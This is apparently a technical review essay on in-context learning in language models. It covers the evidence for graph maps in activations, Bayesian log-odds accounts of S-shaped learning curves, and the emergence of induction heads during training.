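The blogger jackransome tried to remove the map without changing the attention heads. Three shared directions, out of 4,096, accounted for 93.3% of the variation among maps from ten walks on the same grid. Deleting those three lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it almost unchanged at 89.7%.

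Switching off the top 32 "copy heads" lowered accuracy to 28%, and deleting the map as well lowered it to 20%, barely above the chance level of 18.8%. The further drop favours Park and colleagues, because deleting a map with no effect should not lower accuracy. jackransome concluded that the heads account for most of the model's accuracy and that the map is a significant part of how they work.

The post also wrongly reports that Arditi destroyed the map by removing induction heads. The map disappeared only when Arditi removed the previous-token heads. It survived without the induction heads, which is Arditi's best evidence against the original argument.

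Deleting random directions is a weak control here. Principal components are by definition the directions in which the sixteen words differ most, so deleting them makes the words harder to tell apart. In the six-word ring, deleting the two components that form the hexagon leaves opposite words with identical vectors. Copying depends on matching the current word to its earlier occurrences to find what followed it, so making words harder to tell apart would harm copying even if the grid layout had no effect. A stricter control would delete three directions that separate the words equally well but show no grid.

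The same problem affects the test in which Park and colleagues moved a word to another word's place on the map. If the move caused an induction head to treat the current word as the other one, copying would also retrieve the other word's neighbours. Both experiments show that these directions affect the output, but not whether they encode a word's position on a map or its identity.

### Two graphs in one prompt

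*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) arranged the same sixteen words in two graphs, a 4×4 grid and a ring, and alternated 100-token stretches of walks on each. When each graph supplied about half of the prompt, both graphs appeared in Llama-3.1-8B's activations, in directions at right angles to each other.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues argued that copying would produce a single blend of the graphs, but they did not check this against the neighbour-mixing formula. With two graphs, each word's average would include both its grid neighbours and its ring neighbours, and a short simulation could show whether principal component analysis separates the two layouts. Their energy measurements also fit their account poorly. In the ring test, normalised energy rose from 0.785 with a short prompt to 0.828 at 1,400 tokens, although lower values are supposed to mean a better map.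 This change is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.076.

To test whether the model uses the new representations, they used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They made 200 pairs of prompts that ended in the same word, with one prompt from the grid and one from the ring. They replaced the final word's activations in the ring run with those from the grid run. On their scale, 0 means the model still prefers the ring's neighbours and 1 means it prefers the grid's as strongly as in the original grid run.

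| Layer patched (of 32) | Shift towards the grid | Preference for grid neighbours whose links never appeared in the ring prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.598 | −2.814 |
| 26 | 0.860 | 0.492 |
| 30 | 0.987 | 2.000 |

The near-complete transfer at layer 30 is almost inevitable, because by then the model has nearly finished computing its prediction, and the patch carries over the answer along with whatever produced it. Kowalyshyn and colleagues treat the last column as stronger evidence, because the model can't have copied those links from the ring prompt. But the inserted activations come from the grid prompt, where 1,400 tokens of walking would normally have covered every link many times. An induction circuit could have copied the pairs while the model processed that prompt, and the patch would then have carried over the result.

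In another test, they added the average difference between grid and ring activations to new ring prompts. At the strongest setting, this moved predictions 0.449 of the way towards the grid, while a random vector of the same length moved them 0.019. So some difference between the grid and ring activations affects predictions. Adding the average difference was much less effective at raising the probability of specific links that the prompt had not shown.

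Kowalyshyn and colleagues concluded that the model combines copying with a representation of the graph's structure, based partly on a smooth belief-updating curve that they fitted to its accuracy. Their results are compatible with that conclusion, but the patching results can be explained without a representation of the graph's structure. The evidence also comes from a preprint on one model.

### Steps the prompt never showed

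Valid steps that appear nowhere in the prompt are better evidence that a model does more than copy text literally. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in Google's 27-billion-weight Gemma 2 model in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. On a 6×6 grid, they first tested five-word walks that had not appeared in the prompt. Adding the exact test walk near the start of the prompt changed the model's preference for valid words by only a tenth of a standard deviation. They took this as a sign that the model does not rely on copying alone.

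However, an induction circuit copies pairs, and the new walks consisted of pairs that had already appeared. A 6×6 grid has 60 links, or 120 ordered pairs, so a prompt of 1,024 tokens shows each pair between eight and nine times on average. One more appearance should make little difference to the circuit.

Their second, more demanding design used a hidden 4×4 grid. Each place on the grid had four words of similar meaning, such as four animals, and each step of the walk printed one of the four at random. The researchers left out of the prompt certain word pairs whose places were linked. After a long prompt, the model still favoured valid words at these missing transitions. The advantage over a short prompt was 2.2 standard deviations, though the effect was weaker than for ordinary transitions.

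Literal copying of pairs can't explain this result, but a looser kind of copying might, because the words at each place shared a category. A head that treats "dog" and "horse" as similar could learn that animals precede foods without representing the grid. A test with unrelated words at each place would distinguish between looser copying and a representation of the grid.

Hosseini and colleagues also measured how straight a path the activations follow from one token to the next. On the grids, the path became straighter as predictions improved. In question-and-answer prompts, the answers showed no such consistent trend, so the findings about random walks may not extend to ordinary few-shot tasks. The study was correlational, so it can't show that straighter paths help the model on either kind of prompt.

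### Encoded and used

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, by Lepori and colleagues, makes a distinction that helps to sort these results. A representation is encoded if researchers can recover it from the activations. It is used, or "deployable", if it plays a causal role in the model's response. An encoded representation that plays no such role is "inert". The paper focuses mainly on flexible use, where a representation formed in one context helps with a different task.

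They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, on lines and grids of 16 or 25 words. In one condition, the walk was at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply. The models reliably chose valid words in the first condition and struggled in the second. Yet the maps were about equally good in both, and if anything slightly better in the second. The difference in performance remained with prompts of 1,500 tokens.

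This is further evidence that a good map isn't sufficient for good predictions. It is also roughly what we would expect if the model were copying. An induction head looks for earlier occurrences of the current token and copies what followed them. When the model continues a walk, the current token is the walk's last word. At the start of a reply, it is a formatting marker, and no earlier copy of that marker is followed by a word from the walk.

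In their second experiment, the prompt gave the walk, then examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and then a new word for the model to pair. Those pairs never occur side by side in a walk, so the model can't copy them and has to combine the rule with the layout.

The open models struggled on most versions. They reached about 40% on the 4×4 grid, but a model could score 33% there under either rule without a map of the grid. The two-row rule has only eight pairs on this grid, and the prompt showed six of them. The examples and the question therefore mention thirteen of the sixteen words, so a model could guess among the other three. For the one-row rule, it could pick any neighbour seen in the walk.

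Some models scored above 75% on the 4×4 grid when the prompt listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The activations of the same words also reflected the grid less faithfully in the rule examples than in the walk, so the map had formed but did not carry over well to the part of the prompt where the model needed it.

Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when given the coordinates. The researchers had no access to these models' activations, so they couldn't tell whether the models that failed had no map or had one and didn't use it.

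These results undermine a broader interpretation of the original task, that the model learns a layout from the prompt and can then reason with it. But they don't prove that the map has no effect in the task itself, where the model only continues the walk.

### Learning to use a map that is already there

*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, September 2026) reported that the rule task became easier for nine models from seven families when the prompt contained solved versions of it. Core Francisco Park, who led the original graph-tracing paper, was a co-author.

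Matsutani and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models between 0 and 32 demonstrations on five kinds of graph. Each demonstration contained a random walk, examples of a rule that moves two steps to the right, and a correct answer. The words occupied different places in every demonstration, in what they called a separate "world", so the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier one. Demonstrations raised accuracy in every case, but it gradually levelled off as more were added. Demonstrations from graphs of a different shape also helped.

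The researchers tested whether the map itself had improved by training a linear probe, a simple formula for extracting information from activations. The probe projected each word's activations onto two dimensions, or four for one of the graphs, and predicted which words were neighbours. The quality of these predictions and the normalised Dirichlet energy of the words in the walk both barely changed with the number of demonstrations. The model encoded the final graph about as well with no demonstrations as with 32.

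The map's location did change. A probe trained on prompts with demonstrations failed to decode the graph from prompts without them, which suggests that the information had moved to different directions in the activations. Attention at the last token of the prompt also shifted away from the rule examples and towards the walk. The words' activations in the rule examples, where Lepori and colleagues had found the map degraded, came to match the graph more closely.

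To test whether the model uses its map of the graph, Matsutani and colleagues erased the directions that the probe relied on, retrained the probe to find any remaining trace of the graph, and repeated the process. As a control, they erased random directions, matching the size of the change for each word. This control is stricter than jackransome's, but it still doesn't compare the map with other information relevant to the task. Relative to the control, erasing the graph did more damage when the prompt contained demonstrations. The researchers described the model's use of the map as greater but "still partial".

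They also warned that other factors contributed to the gain, including shortcuts such as ruling out words that had already been answers. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much more the model used its map.

This result is the best evidence so far that a map a model forms from the prompt can help it solve a problem that it can't solve by copying pairs. But the result also counts against Park and colleagues' original proposal that models use early examples to build the representation and later ones to exploit it. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations while the quality of the representation stayed flat, so a rising learning curve need not mean that a representation is still forming.

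## Smooth accumulation of evidence that looks like a jump

A learning curve can be flat and then steep even if every example contributes the same amount of evidence. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to several hypotheses about the task in its prompt, and each example raises the probability of the right one. If that hypothesis starts out very improbable, the first few examples raise its probability only slightly, but a later example that provides the same amount of evidence can raise it from a third to a half. On this account, the curve can turn upwards without anything new forming inside the model.

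Researchers who hold this view treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They use "belief" to mean the probability a model assigns to a hypothesis, not a mental state.

### Bayes' rule in log-odds form

Let H be the right hypothesis and R its rival. By Bayes' rule, the probability of H after seeing data D is P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D). Dividing this by the same expression for R cancels P(D) and leaves

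P(H | D) / P(R | D) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | R)]

The odds after the data equal the prior odds (the odds before any data) times the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. If the examples are independent under each hypothesis and every one favours H by the same ratio *r*, then *n* examples multiply the odds by *r*ⁿ. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

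log odds after *n* examples = log prior odds + *n* · log *r*

The log odds *L* change linearly with the number of examples. The bend appears only when we convert *L* back into a probability with the S-shaped logistic function, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)). The slope of the probability is *p*(1 − *p*) · ln *r* per example, which is tiny when *p* is near 0 or 1 and largest when *p* is one half.

Suppose a prompt labels a series of items "yes" or "no". Hypothesis H says that a particular rule determines every label, and hypothesis R says that the labels are coin tosses. R starts out 1,000 times as probable as H. A label that fits the rule has probability 1 under H and ½ under R, so each such label doubles the odds of H over R. The last column below averages the two hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities.

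| Examples | Odds for the rule | Log₂ odds | Belief in the rule | Probability given to the right next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −10 | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0.032 | −5 | 3.1% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 0.256 | −2 | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| 10 | 1.024 | 0 | 50.6% | 75.3% |
| 12 | 4.096 | 2 | 80.4% | 90.2% |
| 15 | 32.8 | 5 | 97.0% | 98.5% |

The first example adds a tenth of a percentage point to the belief and the tenth adds 17 points, although both double the odds. Neither a logarithmic axis nor an all-or-nothing score causes the bend, because the number of examples is on a linear scale and belief is a continuous measure. The curve bends gradually, although fitting two straight lines to it would produce a kink.

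The prior odds determine when belief in a hypothesis rises. If each example favors the hypothesis by 2 to 1, belief passes 50% after about 10 examples when the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against, and after about 20 when they are a million to 1 against. The climb from 5% to 95% takes about 8.5 examples in both cases, but it looks more sudden in the second because the flat stretch before it is longer. More informative examples shorten both the flat stretch and the climb. If each example favors the hypothesis by 10 to 1, the climb takes fewer than three.

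### Coin flips with a hidden pattern

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, looked for curves of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. In a task close to the worked example, they showed a model sequences of heads and tails of different lengths, each repeating a short pattern.

In one version, they asked whether a random process or a non-random algorithm had produced the flips, and recorded the probability of each answer. They tried nine patterns. The model text-davinci-003 stayed highly confident that the flips were random until the sequence reached a certain length, then switched rapidly to high confidence that they were not. That length varied between patterns.

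In the other version, the model continued the sequence, and the score was the total probability it gave to six-flip continuations that matched the pattern. For a three-flip pattern, 3 of the 64 possible continuations match, so chance is 4.7%. One model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, moved sharply from random-looking flips to near-certain repetition. On longer patterns, text-davinci-003's score rose more smoothly and never came close to certainty.

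Bigelow and colleagues used a standard measure of randomness from cognitive science that explains why such a curve should be S-shaped. A fair coin produces any particular sequence of *n* flips with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The measure gives the non-random explanation a probability of 2^(−*d*), where *d* is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Repeating a pattern more times hardly lengthens the program, so *d* stays nearly constant as *n* grows. The log₂ odds against randomness are *n* − *d*, so they rise by about one with each flip. With *d* = 10, this is almost the same as the worked example, and the program's length acts as the prior. A more complicated pattern has a larger *d* and should have a longer flat stretch.

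Bigelow and colleagues went further, taking the S-shaped curves as evidence of model selection, in which only the most probable hypothesis determines the prediction. They associated sudden changes with selection and gradual ones with model averaging, in which predictions blend all the hypotheses according to their probability.

The worked example doesn't support that inference, because its last column is pure averaging and is still S-shaped. Under selection, the probability of the right label would stay at 50% for nine examples and then jump to 100% at the tenth. The speed of the climb is a better test. When the rival is a fair coin, each flip can at most double the odds, so a learner that averages needs at least eight or nine flips to go from 5% to 95%. A faster climb would be evidence for selection, or for some other process that exaggerates small differences in belief.

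Their method did have one advantage over most few-shot studies, which average over many prompts. They followed individual sequences, where a switch remains visible.

### Evidence with diminishing returns

In the simple formula, a hundred examples carry a hundred times as much evidence as one. Real models respond less than that. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, replaced the number of examples *N* with a slower-growing power of it:

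log odds = *b* + γ · *N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the prior log odds, γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly its growth slows. Belief should follow the logistic curve when plotted against *N*^(1−α).

The correction is based on observation, not derived from Bayes' rule. Earlier studies had found that a model's log loss on the *n*-th example falls roughly as a power law, A/*n*^α, above some floor. Summing these terms from the first example to the *N*-th gives approximately A/(1 − α) · *N*^(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues used that sum as the effective amount of evidence, in place of a total proportional to *N*. A plausible reason for the slowdown is that later examples repeat much of what earlier ones showed, whereas the simple formula treats each example as independent.

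The change delays the rise and spreads it out. In the worked example with α = 0.5, where evidence grows with the square root of *N*, belief reaches 3% after 25 examples instead of 5, 51% after 100 instead of 10, and 97% after 225 instead of 15. The curve still starts flat and then steepens on a linear axis.

They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B and two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Most tasks consisted of yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a certain statement. The answers in the examples all fitted one persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The fitting answer was "yes" for half of the questions, so always giving the same answer would be right only half the time. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples, and the researchers averaged the results for each length over 100 randomly drawn sequences.

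They also used activation steering, adding a fixed vector to the model's activations to push its answers towards or away from the persona. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering moved the learning curve left or right, as a change in the prior odds would. The full formula therefore adds a term proportional to the steering strength.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the formula's predicted probabilities and the actual ones averaged 0.98 over five personas, at steering strengths left out of the fitting. The predicted and actual numbers of examples needed to reach 50% correlated at 0.97 for both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and at 0.91 for Qwen. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B switched after only a few examples, and the formula described it just as well (0.98).

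These correlations are limited evidence for the formula. The held-out curves differed from the others in steering strength, not prompt length, so they don't test whether the formula can predict results on long prompts from results on short ones. The researchers also chose tasks that they expected to start low and get close to 100% within 128 examples, so we can't infer from the results how common S-shaped curves are. Finally, they fitted the formula to averages, which can hide abrupt switches on individual prompts, and they noted that the formula describes averages better than raw outputs.

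The formula is also not strictly Bayesian. It equates the probability of a persona-matching answer with belief in the persona, which implies that such an answer has zero probability under the rival hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, a single such answer would then rule out the rival. The smaller models often needed many of them, so they responded to evidence far more slowly than the rule requires. The results support the idea that evidence adds up in log odds, but not that a model gives each example its proper weight.

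### Other formulas fit about as well

A good fit means more when competing formulas fit worse. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, ran that comparison. Their own formula gives the probability of the next example as a weighted average over possible tasks. With two tasks it becomes

(ρ₊ · P₊^(*kn*+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(*kn*+1)) / (ρ₊ · P₊^(*kn*) + ρ₋ · P₋^(*kn*))

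The ρ terms are the prior probabilities of the right and wrong tasks. P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that each task assigns to an example like those in the prompt, and *k* measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. Setting ρ₊ = 1/1,001, P₊ = 1, P₋ = ½ and *k* = 1 reproduces the last column of the worked example.

They compared it with a power law, a bounded power law that flattens at small *n*, and a logistic curve in the logarithm of *n*. One test used small models they had trained on artificial text from five random sources. The other used seven Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights, on tasks including multiple-choice and personality questions. The table gives the typical error as a share of the average probability, so lower is better.

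| Formula | Artificial text, fit to the whole curve | Artificial text, prediction from the first 5% | Real models, fit to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |

The Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, which is the harder test. Its fitted priors for the five sources were also roughly equal, matching the equal amounts of training text the sources had supplied. But this setting suits a Bayesian formula, since every prompt came from one of a few fixed sources. On the real models, most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues concluded that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove it.

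A power law does well here even though it falls fastest at the start, because the form proposed in earlier work describes log loss, and a smooth fall in log loss can produce a late rise in probability. Suppose the loss after *n* examples is 10/√*n*. The probability of the right answer is then 0.005% after one example, 0.7% after four, 8% after 16 and 29% after 64. The average gain per example is 0.2 percentage points over the first interval, 0.6 over the second and 0.4 over the third. This curve also starts slowly and speeds up, but its formula involves no weighing of hypotheses. An S-shaped curve is therefore weak evidence for belief updating, and a better test is whether changing the prior moves the curve as Bayes' rule predicts.

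### Why familiar tasks start high

The flat stretch exists only because the right hypothesis starts out improbable. If the odds in the worked example started even, belief would rise from 50% to 67%, 80%, 89% and 94% over the first four examples, with each gain smaller than the last. Most benchmark tasks resemble this even-odds case, because the training data contains many sentiment labels, multiple-choice questions and translations, and the format or wording of the prompt often identifies the task.

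The largest GPT-3 model's results on removing stray punctuation from words show how quickly this can happen. The first example multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 9, and the next 99 together multiplied them by about 2.5. The simplest reading is that one example was nearly enough for the model to identify the task, and that the remaining errors came from words it still couldn't restore. The curve for a real task depends on the model's skill, which sets the ceiling, as well as on its prior.

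Bigelow and colleagues tested the role of the prior by adding traits that the models expressed more readily, such as an interest in science or music. With some of these traits, belief rose more sharply or levelled off sooner. The formula still described the results, but less closely, with a correlation of 0.87.

Bigelow and colleagues also ran a version of a task that Agarwal and colleagues had used in a 2024 paper on many-shot in-context learning. The model had to label financial sentences as positive, neutral or negative, but with the labels switched round, against their ordinary meanings. It needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas. The sentences and label words are those of an ordinary sentiment task, so the late rise can't come from unfamiliar material. It reflects how strongly the model's training favoured the ordinary meanings.

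Marinescu, Cho and Oermann (2025), in *On the relationship between the choice of representation and in-context learning*, varied the labels more finely. They used a sentiment task with three or five classes and changed only the class names, keeping the sentences and their grouping the same. A search procedure produced sets of names ranging from arbitrary ("biomedical, malware, cloudy") through suggestive ("panic, rage, Cheers") to natural ("fear, angry, happy"). They tested Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights on up to 40 examples, and the smaller two on up to 100.

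With natural names, accuracy started high and soon levelled off. On three classes, it rose from 84% to 87% for the largest model, from 77% to 82% for the middle one and from 58% to 62% for the smallest. Names that started at 40–60% accuracy gained the most, 15 to 25 points. With arbitrary names that started near chance, accuracy barely moved, especially on five classes. The largest model was sometimes an exception, and one of its five-class sets improved a great deal despite starting at only 35%.

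A changing prior would produce roughly this pattern, in which curves that start high flatten early and curves that start low stay flat for longer. If a curve is still flat at 40 examples, the model may be accumulating evidence for a pairing that it initially gave a very low probability, or it may be unable to learn the pairing at all. Marinescu and colleagues smoothed the published curves over a window of ten examples, so a short flat stretch or a sharp bend wouldn't be visible.

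They had expected the labels to set only the starting point, and the examples to add about the same evidence whatever the labels were. The curves for different labels would then be parallel in log odds, but they don't appear to be. With the best labels, accuracy rose from 84% to 87%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.3. With the middling labels, it rose from 50% to 70%, which multiplies them by 2.3. Either the examples were more useful with the middling labels, or accuracy with the best labels had already reached the limit of the model's skill. Marinescu and colleagues described the best labels as already close to the ceiling, which favours the second explanation.

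### Early rises without a strong prior

A curve can also rise early without a high prior if the model is estimating a quantity rather than choosing between distinct hypotheses, as in the worked example. The quantity might be the typical position of each class among the model's activations. The average of *n* noisy examples has an error variance proportional to 1/*n*, so the second example removes half of the variance and the hundredth removes almost nothing. The largest gains in this kind of learning therefore tend to come first.

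Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, found signs of such averaging in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. To build classification tasks from a model's own activations, they ran a set of sentences through the model, picked one direction in its activation space, and labelled each sentence by which side of the average it fell on along that direction. Some directions accounted for much of the variation between sentences and others for very little. The model then saw labelled sentences in a prompt and had to classify a new one.

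Accuracy rose quickly when the labels followed a dominant direction, but it rose little, even over hundreds of examples, when they followed a weak one. To find out how the models learned, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning procedures that used the same activations. The best match was a prototype learner, which averages the examples of each class and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average. A Bayesian version, which also tracked uncertainty about those averages, matched less well. Some of the other procedures were more accurate than the models, so the activations held information that the models did not use.

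That result counts against one particular Bayesian model, not against belief updating in general. The weak directions may correspond to rules with a very low prior. But a low prior explains the result only if researchers can measure the prior independently, because otherwise saying "the prior was low" only restates that the model learned slowly.

### Curves that fall, and examples whose order matters

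Curves that go down are harder to explain as belief updating. When every example is correct, more examples should on average favour the right hypothesis. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* that this broadly holds for classification but not for harder reasoning. They gave models up to 128 examples. For maths problems and questions about detective stories, the examples included worked reasoning as well as answers.

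Accuracy on classification tasks improved steadily with more examples. On reasoning tasks, the accuracy of models that answer without an extended thinking phase was unstable and often fell. Even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion weights, lost accuracy in mathematics as examples were added. Models built for extended reasoning improved. Qwen3-14B rose from 66.18% to 73.07% on geometry problems between 16 and 128 examples, a slow, late gain of about 2.3 points per doubling, with no sign of a jump. Switching off the same model's thinking phase at 128 examples lowered its accuracy to 65.76%.

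Most of their plots of these trends rescale each curve to the same average and spread. The plots therefore show whether a score rose or fell but not by how much, and a gain of one point can look as steep as a gain of twenty.

Performance can also dip before it rises. In the label study, the 1-billion-weight model got worse over roughly the first nine examples with one set of names and then recovered. One of the names was the Nepali word for "danger", and Marinescu and colleagues suggested the model might have needed to translate it before working out the pairing. Whatever the cause, a single sum of evidence that always points the same way can't produce such a dip.

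The order of the examples provides another test, because the log-odds formula adds up the evidence and so gives the same result in any order. Chung and colleagues put the same examples into five random orders. The variation in accuracy stayed low on classification but grew on reasoning tasks as they added examples. The formula with diminishing returns can't explain this growth either, because it counts examples without regard to their position. Simple belief updating therefore fits the classification results much better than the reasoning results.

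### Belief and representation

The evidence so far is compatible with a model both updating its beliefs and building a representation. Bayes' rule describes how predictions should change as evidence arrives. A representation is part of the mechanism that produces those predictions, and the same mechanism could carry out the update. The steering results suggest this, since moving the activations along one line changed the log odds roughly in proportion. If examples move the activations steadily along the same line, the model's output probabilities would follow an S-shaped curve.

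The graph-tracing task shows why a model needs some such machinery. Sixteen words can be arranged on a 4×4 grid in about 2.6 trillion ways, not counting rotations and reflections, so a model can't plausibly keep a separate running total for each. It needs a more compact way to store what the walk has revealed, whether as a map or a record of which words followed which. A smooth belief curve, such as the one Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted to prompts with two graphs, is compatible with either.

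Xiong and colleagues found that as examples accumulated on the easier tasks, the two classes became easier to separate in the model's final-layer activations. Across all conditions, a measure of this separability had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. But the model computes its output directly from the final layer, so better separation there is nearly the same thing as better accuracy. Measurements from earlier layers would give better evidence of whether separability or accuracy improved first.

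The two accounts do conflict in their stronger forms. If early examples create a structure that later ones build on, later examples should raise the log odds more than early ones, and a plot of log odds against the number of examples should bend upwards. Under belief updating, each example adds the same amount or, with diminishing returns, less, so the plot should be straight or bend downwards. An ordinary accuracy plot can't separate the two accounts, because both predict a slow start and a fast rise.

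The conversion to log odds needs care because performance differs from belief. In the worked example, the probability of the right label starts at 50%, and only the part above 50% reflects belief in the rule. Taking the log odds of the raw probability would produce an upward bend even though each example adds the same amount of evidence. Subtracting the starting level fixes this but makes the result sensitive to small errors. At five examples, an error of one percentage point either way in the 51.6% figure would put the belief anywhere from about 1% to 5%, a difference equal to the evidence from more than two examples. Distinguishing the accounts would take very precise measurements on the flat part of the curve, where researchers usually have the least reason to collect them.

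A second test is to change the prior by giving the model an instruction that states the task. If early examples matter only as evidence, the instruction should move the whole curve to the left. If the model needs them to build a new structure, it should still need them after reading the instruction. The steering results favour belief updating, but only for personas and labels that the model could already produce. They don't show what would happen with a structure that is new to the model, such as a random arrangement of words on a grid.

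The order of examples could also separate the accounts, since a structure that later examples depend on has to come first. Chung and colleagues raised accuracy by up to 5.42 points on a mathematics task with 64 examples by arranging worked problems so that each led gradually to the next. The earlier examples may have prepared the model for later ones, or the model may have given more weight to the most recent examples and the new order happened to put useful ones last. Shuffling only the earlier examples and keeping the last few fixed would tell these explanations apart.

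## The abrupt appearance of in-context learning during training

The learning curves discussed so far come from finished models. During training, a circuit can be missing from one snapshot of a model and working in a later one. The best-documented jump during training is in how well models use context. Researchers have linked it to the induction circuit, which copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

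### A jump in the use of context

At the AI company Anthropic, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 language models through training. Their in-context learning score is

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

averaged over many texts. A model with more text to go on usually predicts better, so the score is negative, and its size shows how much the extra 450 tokens help. This is a broader notion than learning a task from examples, because any useful context counts.

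Early in training, the in-context learning score, which is the difference in log loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, was below 0.15 in size. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it grew to about 0.4, where it stayed. At 0.4, the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Log loss is a continuous metric, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced this jump. Olsson and colleagues' conclusions also held when they varied the two token positions.

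The ordinary training loss has a bump in the same window. It normally falls more and more slowly, but here it falls faster for a while, which happens nowhere else in training. Individual predictions suggest that this is because the models had just started to copy earlier pairs of tokens. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became better at completing "Dursleys", a name that appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

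Induction heads formed in the same window. Single-layer models, which can't form induction heads because the circuit needs two layers, had no bump and developed little in-context learning.

How sudden the change looks depends on how often Olsson and colleagues saved snapshots of the models. For the small models, they saved one about every 50 million tokens. The transition in these models ran from roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens, which spans about 40 snapshots and a fifth of the training run, so it is better described as a steep rise than a discontinuity. For the larger models, with up to 13 billion weights, they saved snapshots only at each doubling of the number of steps, which leaves just one or two between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. They acknowledged that two curves rising together at this resolution is weaker evidence of a connection.

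The score also doesn't reflect how few-shot ability varies with model size. After the jump, the score was about the same for a tiny two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights, because the larger models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text. Yet few-shot accuracy in the GPT-3 family depended heavily on size. The jump therefore shows that models began to use distant context, but not that they acquired the general ability to learn tasks from examples at the same moment.

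### Altered architectures and ablations

Induction heads and the jump in in-context learning may appear together because they share a cause. The model might first learn to combine heads in different layers at that point, which would make induction heads possible along with much else. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture.

An attention head compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier position. An induction head at a second "apple" needs to find the word that came after the first one. In a one-layer model the key at that word, say "bird", carries no information about "apple". The researchers let each head blend neighbouring keys:

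new key at position *j* = *s* · (key at *j*) + (1 − *s*) · (key at *j* − 1)

The model learns a value of *s* between 0 and 1 during training. The key at "bird" can now also describe "apple", so one layer is enough. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Cooperation between layers can't explain the jump in a one-layer model, so this experiment counts against the common cause, at least for small models.

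Olsson and colleagues also switched off attention heads one at a time. In small models made only of attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward networks, the ablations were harder to interpret, because the two kinds of component can work together. The researchers had no ablations for the full-scale models. They rated their own evidence as follows:

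| Models | Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Induction heads account for most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward networks | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

In the largest model, some heads that passed the copying test also matched more abstract patterns. One prompt labelled word pairs such as "June grape" or "blue pear" by whether the first word was a month or a colour and the second an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. This makes it plausible that induction heads matter for few-shot learning in large models, but a few chosen examples can't show how much they matter.

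### How gradual parts can produce a jump

An induction circuit needs a head that records the previous token, a head that finds the matching record, and a way to pass the matched token to the output. If one of these is missing, the other two have almost no effect. Suppose the circuit's performance is the product of three quantities that each rise steadily from 0 to 1. When each reaches 0.2, the product is only 0.008, and at 0.5 it is 0.125. Almost half of the rise comes after each quantity has passed 0.8.

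Training makes the bend sharper, because it adjusts each part according to how much that part would reduce the loss. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, described this with a small model. In its simplest form, training adjusts *a*, *b* and *c* to bring their product to 1, with the loss

½(1 − *abc*)²

Under gradient descent, the standard training method, *a* grows at the rate *bc*(1 − *abc*), and *b* and *c* follow the same pattern. Each of the three barely changes while the other two are small. The table shows what happens when the quantities free to change start at 0.1 and the rest stay fixed at 1.

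| Time | Each part, all three learning | Product, all three learning | Product, two learning | Product, one learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.2% | 35.5% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.5% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
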